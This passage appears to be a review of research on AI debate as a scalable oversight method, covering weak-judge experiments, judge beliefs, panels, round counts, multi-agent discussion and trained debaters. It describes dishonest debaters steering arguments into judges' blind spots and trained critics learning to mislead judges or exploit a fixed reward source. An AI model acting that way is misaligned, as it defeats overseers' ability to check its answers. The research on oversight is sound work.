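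Debate looks far better than the other games only because a judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing. Engels and colleagues point out that guessing almost never wins the other games. With a success rate of 51.7%, the judge got almost no useful information from the debate. This figure is extrapolated from small samples, so it doesn't show that debate must fail at this distance, but it gives no reason to expect success either.

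### Asking the models to settle it themselves

When weak judges can't decide who won an argument, the strong models can instead try to resolve their disagreement before the judge steps in. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two strong models the shared goal of finding the right answer. In each round, both models looked for the crux of their disagreement (the specific premise or step that separated them), and then kept their answer or adopted the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five rounds of replies. In the comparison debates, neither model could change its answer.

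The researchers selected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two models disagreed and exactly one was right. Two weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, served as judges in the main experiment. The table gives average accuracy. The last column shows the score a judge would get by always siding with the model that was right more often on that set of questions.

| Strong models | Judge alone | Two separate consultants | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Always trusting the better model |
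|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Overall | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Judges scored 19.6% when choosing alone among all the options, and 49.2% when a debate narrowed the choice to two. Guessing at random between those two would score 50%, so the increase doesn't show that debate helped. Judges did better when they read two separate explanations instead of a debate, so having the models argue with each other seems to have made the right answer harder to recognise.

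Disagreement resolution had the highest average, but it hardly uses the judge. The models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and in the cases the researchers counted, GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. In practice, this is close to multi-agent discussion, in which models exchange answers until they agree, without a weaker judge. If both models settle on the wrong answer, the judge is unlikely to correct it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, but debate was designed partly for models that might not.

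Their results also varied with the judge's strength. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, they added GPT-4 as a stronger judge and ranked the three judges by how well they did alone. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judges, but debate led by about 3 or 4 points with the other two groups. They think a stronger judge can follow both sides and learn from the conflict, while a weaker one finds it easier to accept a conclusion the models have already reached.

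All these experiments used free-form debate, without the recursive structure the theory requires. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this style of debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### What five pairings can show

Debate can also help less when the judge is more capable. Elasky and colleagues gave the finished code transcripts from the large Qwen pairing to a judge as large as the debaters. The macro-F1 score after debate hardly changed, from 0.833 to 0.837, but the score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the new judge could find more of the errors without a critic.

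This is the best evidence that debate helps only when the critic outperforms the judge, because the researchers changed the judge and kept everything else the same. The comparison across the five pairings is much weaker evidence. Even if the gap between critic and judge were unrelated to debate's benefit, the three pairings that gained would have the three largest gaps one time in ten, since there are ten ways to pick three pairings out of five. Elasky and colleagues also considered other explanations before settling on this one, which makes a chance match more likely. Some of the match is arithmetic, because a judge who does badly alone leaves more room both for a better critic and for improvement after debate.

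No such experiment tested the condition that the judge must check the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained, and neither held in the two that didn't, so we can't tell from the data whether either condition alone would be enough. The three successful pairings were also the most capable ones, and two of them were the only pairings tested on grids. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of their conditions from those of general ability. Because the critic and judge always came from the same developer, they may also share blind spots that a critic from another developer would not have.

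The large Qwen models gained on code and mathematics, and the Gemini and Claude models gained on grid puzzles. The gpt-oss models gained nothing on code and, in mathematics, did no better than a judge that read only the solution. The smallest Qwen judge didn't clearly gain on any task. On the 2024 questions on general knowledge, science and logic, the gains over direct answering were small at best. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to test their own critic and judge on a small set of problems with known answers before relying on debate, which is sensible whether or not the two conditions hold more widely.

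## Can debate correct a judge's mistaken beliefs?

In two experiments, from 2025 and 2026, debate made people more accurate on questions they had already answered. Most of its advantage over consultancy came from keeping judges who were already right from switching to a wrong answer. People who started with a false view of the whole topic were still wrong more often than right after the debate. Most AI judges gained little accuracy, and some became less accurate.

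Debate can look effective when judges already knew the answers, but prior beliefs can also hide a real effect. Suppose half the judges hold a true view of a topic and answer 90% of questions correctly, while the other half hold a false view and answer 10% correctly. If debate strengthens each group's existing view, moving their accuracy to 95% and 5%, the average stays at 50%. To detect this, experimenters have to count how many judges changed their answer in each direction.

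Debaters can also exploit a judge's existing beliefs. In the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held in 29% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, though that is only about seven debates.

### Disputed claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) looked for judges with strong views. They surveyed 650 people and picked 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges assessed 121 claims, such as the claim that home-made cloth masks filter out the virus less well than surgical ones. Experts had checked the answers against scientific articles.

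Each judge answered true or false, then read either a three-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a three-round consultancy with one copy, and answered again. The researchers gave the models web pages to cite, including misinformation that supported the false side. The judges could question the models but couldn't open the pages.

| Judges | Before → after debate | Before → after consultancy |
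|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Mainstream judges ended up 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The gap was 4.7 points among sceptics, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, so the gaps differed because the groups responded differently to consultancy. Sceptics started only 2 points lower than mainstream judges, so a sceptical outlook didn't mean being wrong about these particular claims.

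In the mainstream group, judges went from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions, in both debate and consultancy. But they went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and only 8.6% of debates. Across both groups, judges who had first answered correctly gave up the right answer half the time when a consultant argued for a falsehood.

The comparison has one serious weakness. All 68 people did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, partly because they had taken part thoughtfully. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Judges started with about the same accuracy in both formats, so the debate judges didn't know more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

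### Little-known science and technology

Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having each person judge only once. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on 100 subtopics within ten topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror molecules and exoplanets. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, such as that people have or haven't built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, read a debate or a consultancy about them, and chose again. About half began by believing the false general statement. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote every speech, and each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. In all, 507 people took part in five experiments, two of which added a discussion among judges.

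| Format | Right before → after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 4 people | 19 people |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 18 people | 16 people |

The rise with debate is statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), but that test covers the change within debate, not the gap between debate and consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy again came mostly from talking fewer people out of right answers. Only 4 of the 38 people who started out right switched to a wrong answer after debate, compared with 18 of 41 after consultancy. Debate corrected 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong (35%), and consultancy corrected 16 of 39 (41%). A lone consultant seems to persuade people whether it argues for the right answer or the wrong one, and having an opponent seems to make them harder to mislead.

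Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. After debates, confidence was a more useful guide to accuracy. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements with confidence of at least 75, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%.

Debate didn't fully overcome a false general belief. Among people who held one, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Among people with the true general belief, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, as each group had fewer than 50 people.

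A separate experiment tested whether a correction would carry over to a related question. For example, a judge might read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the ordinary debates. The evidence is weak because 58.4% isn't significantly above chance, and the difference between the two experiments could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

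The rules may also have made lying harder than usual. Each debater had to keep to its side's general position, so the one defending the false account of American policy had to argue that no reliable supersonic airliner existed. Its opponent could rebut this by mentioning Concorde. Without that rule, the lying debater could have conceded the point about Concorde and disputed something less familiar.

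### Believing the adviser

Judges may also have beliefs about the AI system itself. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct, and confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 people questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from a model they knew was usually, but not always, right. After researching online, they became more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. Half of them also received a list of questions to research, written by the same model, but this gave them no overall advantage.

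Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people chatting with a model had done better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and accuracy was highest among those who had exchanged none. This suggests that many answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. If a person knows 40 answers out of 100 and the model gets 75% of the other 60 right, this strategy scores 85% without the person catching any of the model's errors. The strategy no longer improves on the model alone once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

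In a pilot with 192 people, the model alone scored 75%. People who could chat with it scored 69%, and those who also read one argument for each answer scored 73%. This is no evidence that single-round debate is more accurate than trusting the model, and Recchia and colleagues didn't test multi-round debate. In the COVID-19 and science experiments, neither side argued for "the AI's answer", so judges had no AI answer to defer to, whereas a supervisor checking a real system's output usually knows which answer came from the system.

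### Model judges

Carro and colleagues first had eight models judge the same debates without telling them what to believe. They then instructed each model to hold either the true or the false general belief, because otherwise the models would mostly have started out right. The table shows accuracy before and after debate.

| Judge | No instructed belief | Told the true belief | Told the false belief |
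|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 81.0% → 70.0% | 25.2% → 32.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | 77.0% → 62.0% | 11.3% → 17.5% |
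| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 81.5% → 74.1% | 44.7% → 13.5% |

When judges were not instructed to hold a belief, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss in accuracy were statistically significant. When GPT-5.2 was instructed to hold a belief, debate raised its accuracy by 13 points if the belief was true and lowered it by 11 if the belief was false. These effects nearly cancel out, so the average shows a gain of only 1 point.

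The three small models at the bottom mostly suffered from position bias. With no instructed belief, Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first on the page and 42% when it came second. For Gemma the figures were 68% and 27%. These models' losses are therefore weak evidence of whether the arguments were convincing.

In the COVID-19 study, Rahman and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, giving it personas that matched the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. After debates, it scored 77.3% with a persona and 78.5% if the debaters also knew the persona. Without a persona it scored 69.8%, about the same as people. A persona gives the model no new facts, so the reason for the improvement is unclear. Judging more like the participants doesn't explain it, because the model agreed with its human counterpart in 66% of debates with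 a persona and 68% without one. The team also tested model judges, but no people, on 184 climate claims. Because 146 of those claims were true, a judge that always answered "true" would have scored 79%.

### Why people gained and most models didn't

Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of the facts about Concorde or exoplanets were probably in the models' training data, but many participants didn't know them. If so, the result with human participants resembles those of the hidden-evidence experiments.

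The models also had less room to improve, which may explain more of the contrast than it first seems to. When they weren't instructed to hold a belief, the five larger models gave a total of 115 wrong answers before the debates. Debate corrected 42 of these, or 37%, almost the same as the 35% for people. It turned 41 of their 865 right answers into wrong ones, or 5%, compared with 11% for people. Because the models started with far more right answers than wrong ones, these losses nearly cancelled out the corrections. The models varied widely, though. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 5 of its 28 mistakes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10 of 16. Some of the people were also presumably guessing, which would make their answers easier to change than firm beliefs.

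The instructed beliefs are a poor stand-in for real ones. A model told to believe that nobody has built a supersonic airliner presumably still has the facts about Concorde. The researchers also told each model to answer from the assigned perspective and to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model handled these conflicting requests. Before the debate, the models' specific answers matched their instructed belief 87% of the time, whereas people's answers matched their own general belief 67% of the time. For three of the models, the researchers also tried to produce the false belief by altering internal activations, but without written instructions this barely worked on Llama or Qwen.

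A large gap in ability doesn't explain the difference either, since people were presumably further behind Claude Opus 4.5 on these topics than GPT-5.2 was. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debater to benefit, and the small models too weak to evaluate the debater's arguments, but they didn't vary the gap while holding other things constant.

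### Panels of judges

Voudouris, Witte and colleagues argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), which Carro and colleagues summarise, that systematic errors by judges could let a dishonest debater win. In the hospital debate, Alice could split her argument so that its only false part is something the judge wrongly believes, perhaps that an apostrophe in a surname can't affect a database. Bob would point to the false claim and still lose. The outcome then depends on how well the judge assesses the claims a dishonest debater can steer towards, and average accuracy may be a poor guide to that.

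Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a varied jury might reduce the risk. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of open research problems, similarly proposes pooling several people's ratings, giving more weight to confident ratings, and letting raters talk before they decide.

Pooling helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 65% of the time. On a question where most people share a misconception and each judge has only a 30% chance of being right, the majority is right just 22% of the time. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models that mark answers as correct or incorrect, the variance of a panel's error is proportional to

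*ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*

for *K* judges with error rate *ε* and an average correlation *ρ* between their errors. Three independent judges cut the variance to a third of a single judge's, but with a correlation of 0.9 it stays at 93%. The best three-model jury in that study scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single model, because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

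Carro and colleagues formed 72 human panels after the fact by grouping people who had read the same debate. With majority voting, the panels' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains are significant, and 65.3% is the highest final accuracy for people in any format.

These gains of almost 20 points overstate what the panels added, because majority voting pushes scores further from 50%. It lowers a starting score just below 50% and raises a final score above it. In the three experiments that supplied the panels, individual judges' accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time would reach about 63% by majority vote, close to what the panels scored.

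Discussion among people did not improve accuracy. Groups of two to four chatted for up to ten minutes after the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while their confidence rose. When a person instead discussed the debate with two language models, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

For panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, debate produced no significant gain under either voting method, and seven judges did no better than three. Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted as wrong the 4% of panels that never agreed. The copies also tended to switch to the majority's answer, whether or not it was right.

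Mixed panels of seven, drawn from five models with different personas, improved in accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. This fits the argument for varied juries, but the researchers changed the models and the personas together, so either could be responsible. They didn't test voting in mixed panels. Because the debaters argued for fixed statements, they couldn't steer the debate towards a shared blind spot, which is the attack juries are supposed to prevent.

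## Do later rounds add accuracy?

Later rounds have added little or nothing to judges' accuracy in experiments with debaters that weren't trained to win. Judges made most of their gains in the first round, and one weaker judge became less accurate as debates went on. Voting alone can produce much of the gain from multi-agent discussion, in which several equal models exchange answers and then vote, though people also cite that gain as evidence for debate.

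### Judged debates of different lengths

Three studies compared shorter and longer debates, and a fourth let the judge decide when to stop. In the table, a positive change means the judge was more accurate after the longer debate. The 95% margins for Elasky and colleagues are approximate and were calculated from the number of verdicts that changed.

| Study and task | Judge | Rounds compared | Change in accuracy | Uncertainty |
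|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 400 questions on hidden stories | GPT-4-Turbo | 1 to 6 | No gain | Standard error of about 2 points on each score |
| The same questions | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1 to 6 | Falls after round 2 | The same |
| Kenton and colleagues, nine sets of 128 questions | Up to four models | 1 and 3 | No significant difference | 95% ranges for each score, none for the difference |
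| Michael and colleagues, hidden stories | People | Judge's choice, 2.7 on average | Unknown | Length not assigned |
| Elasky and colleagues, 120 grid puzzles | Gemini 3 Flash | 1 and 3 | +0.8 points | ±1.6 |
| 119 grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 and 3 | +0.8 | ±4.4 |
| 976 programs | Qwen3.5-35B | 1 and 3 | −0.8 | ±1.2 |
| 982 programs | gpt-oss-20B | 1 and 3 | +1.1 | ±1.6 |
| 988 programs | Qwen3-4B | 1 and 3 | +0.2 | ±2.3 |

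Khan's debaters chose each speech from 16 drafts, and Kenton's normally chose from four, so the first two studies don't quite show what happens without any selection for winning.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate, but accuracy in consultancy improved with more rounds. Khan and colleagues think that as it asked more questions, the judge became less inclined to believe the consultant. Debate's lead over consultancy therefore depends partly on the number of rounds.

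The reason the extra rounds of debate didn't help is less clear. Khan and colleagues suggest that the debater with the wrong answer became more persuasive as rounds went on. But when GPT-4-Turbo rated drafts for persuasiveness in their draft-selection data, its ratings of the wrong side's speeches fell over successive rounds and its ratings of the right side's speeches rose. Kenton and colleagues suggest instead that the first pair of speeches may already be enough to answer these questions, which would leave little to gain from pointing out flaws in the other side's case.

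Debaters also used their later speeches badly. When Khan and colleagues examined the debates that human judges got wrong, they often found the honest debater repeating quotations from earlier rounds when it could have presented new ones. In 26% of those debates, the honest debater hadn't responded adequately to its opponent.

Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy from shortening debates from three rounds to one, with or without a hidden article. Their test could have missed a small gain. The five text-only sets with no hidden article had 640 questions in total, so a difference of 3 or 4 points there might not have been statistically significant.

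Kenton and colleagues' analysis of failed debates suggests one reason why a good rebuttal may not help. They read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which Gemini Pro 1.5, their strongest judge, had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use it. Another round would have given this judge more correct reasoning, which it might also have overlooked. Kenton and colleagues call their result on rounds a mildly negative sign for debate, though they think trained debaters might learn to use the extra speeches better.

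### When judges choose the length

The human debates that Michael and colleagues ran averaged 2.7 rounds, but that average doesn't measure how much each round added to accuracy. Judges presumably continued when they were unsure, so the longer debates were probably about harder questions. Suppose judges stop after one round on 100 easy questions and get 90 right. On 100 hard questions, they would get 55 right if they stopped after one round, but they continue to three rounds and get 70. Accuracy is then 20 points lower in the longer debates, even though the extra rounds raised it by 15 points.

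The scoring rule in that experiment gives a rough average value for a round. Human debates gave judges an average of 0.09 bits of information per round, about as much as moving from 50% to 53% confidence in the right answer. The figure is low partly because logarithmic scoring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Each decision to continue subtracted 0.05 from the judge's score, so the average round added slightly more than the penalty took away.

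In human consultancies, and in debates and consultancies with GPT-4, each round added an average of 0.01 bits or less. Judges in those formats would have scored better on average by reporting 50% at the start and stopping there. Because the per-round figures are averaged over whole sessions, they can't show whether the third round added as much as the first.

### What the later speeches changed

The comparison by Elasky and colleagues is more precise because the judge assessed the same answers after seeing only the two opening turns and after seeing the full six-turn debate. In the three pairings that gained from debate, the two versions led to the same verdict on 99.2% of problems for Gemini, 96.3% for the large Qwen models and 94.1% for Claude. Some of the differences may be chance variation between two runs of the same judge.

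For the large Qwen pairing, the researchers also tried two sizes of judge and two sets of instructions. The later speeches did not raise the macro-F1 score in any of the four combinations. The score was 0.846 or 0.847 after the openings and between 0.833 and 0.847 after the full debate.

Later speeches sometimes seem to have made the judge less accurate. Elasky and colleagues looked at programs that the judge had accepted after the openings, when the proposer and critic agreed, but rejected after the full debate. The judge tended to invent a counterexample, often making arithmetic mistakes. It had been instructed to distrust the proposer's defence and check the program itself. With simpler instructions, the judge scored the same after the openings as after the full debate.

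The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, changed its verdict much more often. The later speeches turned 104 rejections into acceptances and only 28 acceptances into rejections. Wrongly rejected programs fell from 11.4% to 7.5% of all verdicts, but wrongly accepted programs rose from 11.1% to 14.9%, so its accuracy hardly changed. The later speeches made the judge more lenient without making it better at telling correct programs from wrong ones, which is a change for the worse if the verdicts are to serve as rewards.

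The full debates also cost more. Judging an existing answer to a grid puzzle with the Gemini pairing cost about $0.13 with the critic's opening alone and $0.49 with the full debate. For the large Qwen pairing, the cost per program rose from about $0.02 to $0.06. Elasky and colleagues recommend a single independent critique for labeling an answer once. They don't extend this advice to training, where speeches that leave the verdict unchanged might still be useful.

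However, the single-round debates in these studies differ. In a proposer-critic debate, the critic has already read the answer, so one round includes a direct attack on it. In the one-round debates that Khan's and Kenton's teams ran, both sides wrote their openings without seeing each other's, so neither replied to the other. Elasky and colleagues' finding is compatible with criticism being very useful, provided the first criticism is good enough. The other two results are stronger evidence against the theory, because the judges did about as well with two independent arguments as when the debaters could answer each other.

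### Discussion without a judge

Multi-agent discussion is often called "multi-agent debate", although it has no separate, weaker judge. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known version. Several copies of one model each answer a question, then read the others' answers and give a new one. They repeat this over several rounds as their answers converge. The aim is to get better answers in subjects such as mathematics.

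Suppose five models are each right 70% of the time, and the group is right 84% of the time after discussing and voting. That looks like a 14-point gain from discussion. But if the models make their mistakes independently, they would have reached 84% by voting on their first answers:

- All five are right 17% of the time.
- Exactly four are right 36% of the time.
- Exactly three are right 31% of the time.

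A fair comparison also has to account for cost. One round of discussion after the first answers produces ten answers, five original and five revised. Nine independent answers would cost about the same, and a majority vote among nine such models is right 90% of the time. Copies of the same model share many mistakes, so the real gain from voting would be smaller, but those shared mistakes affect the discussion too.

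In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues compared discussion with majority voting, using equal numbers of responses. According to Kenton and colleagues, they found that discussion did no better on reasoning tasks. Not all experiments match these numbers. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues compare a discussion that produces ten answers with a baseline vote among five first answers.

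### Why talking may not help the average model

Liu and colleagues build on a 2025 explanation by Choi and colleagues, who treated each model's belief in the right answer as a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example, because the gambler may win or lose any bet but gains nothing on average.

In a debate among five models, one model's belief can be represented as a bag of ten tokens, seven marked with the right answer and three with a wrong one. The model answers by drawing a token at random and putting it back, so it is right 70% of the time. It then reads all five models' answers, including its own, and adds a matching token for each. If the other models are also right 70% of the time, an average of 3.5 of the five new tokens will be right. The bag will then hold an average of 10.5 right tokens out of 15, which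 is still 70%.

In any one discussion, the share would rise to 80% if all five models answered correctly and fall to 60% if only two did. Over many discussions, these changes cancel out. The final vote may still be right more often than a single model, but a vote taken before the discussion would have had the same advantage.

Discussion can even eliminate the accuracy gained by voting. If the five models talk until they always agree, the group is right only as often as each member. Assuming each model is still right 70% of the time, the group scores 70%, compared with 84% if it had voted before the discussion.

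Real models may behave differently. For example, they might all switch to the most common answer. Each model would then be right 84% of the time, up 14 points, but the group would give the same answer as it would have in an immediate vote. An experimenter who compared a single model's accuracy before and after discussion would credit the discussion with a gain that voting could have produced.

The argument assumes that the other models whose answers a model sees are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. It also assumes that the model counts those answers without checking the reasoning behind them. If the model can tell a good argument from a bad one, discussion may help.

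### Diminishing gains and growing agreement

Liu and colleagues add this kind of checking to the theory and call it "private critique". In the token picture, suppose the model also adds five tokens each round to reflect its own assessment of the arguments. If an average of 3.5 of these are right, the expected share of right tokens stays at 70%. If four are right, the expected share after one round rises to 14.5 out of 20, or 72.5%.

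In general, the expected gain in round *t* is

*δ* / (*S* + *tC*),

where *S* is the number of tokens at the start, *C* is the number added each round, and *δ* is how many more right tokens the critique adds than it would if it merely matched the model's current belief. Here *S* is 10, *C* is 10 and *δ* is 0.5. If *δ* stays the same, the model gains 2.5 points in the first round of discussion, 1.7 in the second, 1.3 in the third and 1.0 in the fourth. Ten rounds would add about 10 points, a quarter of them in the first. If the critique is worse than the model's current belief, *δ* is negative and each round makes the model less accurate.

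Meanwhile, the models are reading more and more of the same material, so their answers become more alike. As with panels of judges, a correlation of *ρ* between answers weakens a vote, so that *N* models are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent models, and at 0.9 they are worth 1.1. Liu and colleagues think these two effects explain why groups of models often improve in the early rounds, peak quickly and sometimes decline.

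That account is plausible, but the mathematics doesn't predict the round at which accuracy will peak. The second formula shows that agreement weakens the case for voting, but it gives only an upper limit on how often a vote can be wrong. For five independent models that are each right 70% of the time, choosing between two answers, that limit is 250%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

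The shrinking gains also follow partly from how the model represents evidence. Each round adds the same number of tokens to a growing bag, so later evidence always counts for less. This suits debates in which many small considerations accumulate, but not those in which someone finds a fatal counterexample in round four and a sensible reader would abandon the answer at once. The recursive debates described earlier depend on such late evidence, since the last and smallest claim can decide the outcome.

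Discussion can also produce a correct answer that nobody proposed at first, which a vote among the first answers can't do. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns written descriptions of planning problems, in areas such as logistics, into mathematical models that a computer can solve. Several teams of AI agents, built on different language models, each write a formulation and run it through a solver. They then discuss their work until their numerical results match or they reach a maximum number of rounds. Sometimes they arrived at a correct formulation even though every team had started with a wrong one.

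The solver may explain much of the improvement, since it gives the teams reliable feedback that they couldn't get from each other. Matching results also don't prove that a formulation is correct, because two teams can misread the problem in the same way. Still, Lin and colleagues give a good reason not to assume that the martingale argument applies to all discussion.

### From equal models to a weaker judge

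None of this applies directly to a weak judge overseeing stronger debaters. The martingale argument is about models that revise their own answers. In an assigned-side debate, the two debaters never change sides, so there is no majority to count, and accuracy depends on how the judge's belief changes. The judge receives arguments from stronger models, rather than from equals that are as likely to be right as it is. Those models may have information the judge lacks, and one of them has been assigned to defend a falsehood.

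The idea of private critique is more useful here, since each round may teach something to a judge who can follow the debate and further mislead one who can't. The fall in GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy would fit the second case, though Khan and colleagues attribute it to the weaker judge's inability to deliberate effectively over more rounds. The theory alone can't predict which will happen with a new judge, because that depends on the judge's skill and on what the debaters say.

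Voting also requires trust in the models that vote. Lin and colleagues left out a judge because it would bring its own biases to the result. In scalable oversight, developers want a judge because the stronger models might share a mistake or even be trying to deceive them. If all five models give the same false answer, a vote will confirm it. Debate was meant to expose such an answer by rewarding one model for attacking it. If debate doesn't beat voting when the models cooperate, that doesn't show it would fail at this task, and beating voting wouldn't show that debate works with a weak judge.

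The time spent on another round could instead be used to get another judge's verdict. Khan and colleagues had several people judge each question, then pooled their votes, weighted by confidence. With up to six judges per question, this raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Extending debates beyond two rounds gave their model judges no such improvement. The comparison is loose, since one result comes from people and the other from models, and the pooled result rests on only 47 questions. Khan and colleagues also don't know whether pooling helped by averaging out the judges' mistakes or by reducing the damage from poor speeches by the honest debater.

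## What happens when debaters are trained to win?

Training debaters to win a judge's verdict has made models' own answers more accurate in some experiments, but it has also taught critics to win by misleading the judge. In the most encouraging result, from a 2026 experiment on mathematics problems, training with a critic stopped a model's accuracy from falling as the model learned to please the judge. Adding a rebuttal helped there only after the researchers weakened the judge. All the evidence comes from research projects, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

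### Self-play against a fixed judge

In self-play, one model plays both sides and learns from the results. On the leap-year question, the model would write a solution as Alice, then several critiques of it as Bob. Suppose the judge accepts the solution in six of eight votes after one critique and in two of eight after another. Bob's reward is 0.25 for the first critique and 0.75 for the second, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write critiques like the second. The algorithm also compares several of Alice's solutions to the same problem in this way. If two critiques lead to the same votes, they earn the same reward, even if one exposes a real error and the other invents one.

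To train all the speeches in a debate at once, Kenton and colleagues picked one speech in each practice debate at random and kept everything before it fixed. They generated several versions of that speech and continued the debate from each one to a verdict, which showed how much the speech affected the outcome.

The judge usually stays fixed while the debaters train. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model trained hard against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something else prevents it. They hope an opposing debater can prevent this.

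### Best-of-N selection

Training large models is expensive, so some researchers imitate it with best-of-*N* selection. They generate many answers, have the judge score them, and keep the one with the highest score. The model itself doesn't change. If a pool contains *P* answers and one of them ranks *r*th from the bottom, the probability that it comes out on top in *n* random draws is

(*r*/*P*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*P*)^*n*.

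If one answer is drawn at random from 50, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected. With ten draws, that chance rises to 18%, and the selected answer is one of the judge's top ten 89% of the time.

Selection and training both favour whatever the judge prefers, so selection can give an early warning of where training might lead. But selection can only choose from what the model already writes, while training can gradually build up behaviour the model would almost never have produced at the start. Selection also starts over on every question, so it can't show whether a trick that works on one would spread to others.

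### Early training on hidden stories

In a 2023 research update from Anthropic, Radhakrishnan described an early attempt to train debaters. Copies of a model based on Claude 2 argued for different answers to QuALITY questions before a judge who couldn't see the story. Each debate had a single round because the company's earlier models had often failed to engage with their opponents or stay coherent over several rounds. The debaters became better at winning, and selecting the best of several drafts improved them further. However, the debaters' skill was not strongly linked to the judge's accuracy.

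Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but that was because Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers to other questions. A judge trained on the same questions without any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the training seems to have taught the judge to read arguments better. The result doesn't show that a fixed judge becomes more accurate when debaters get better at winning.

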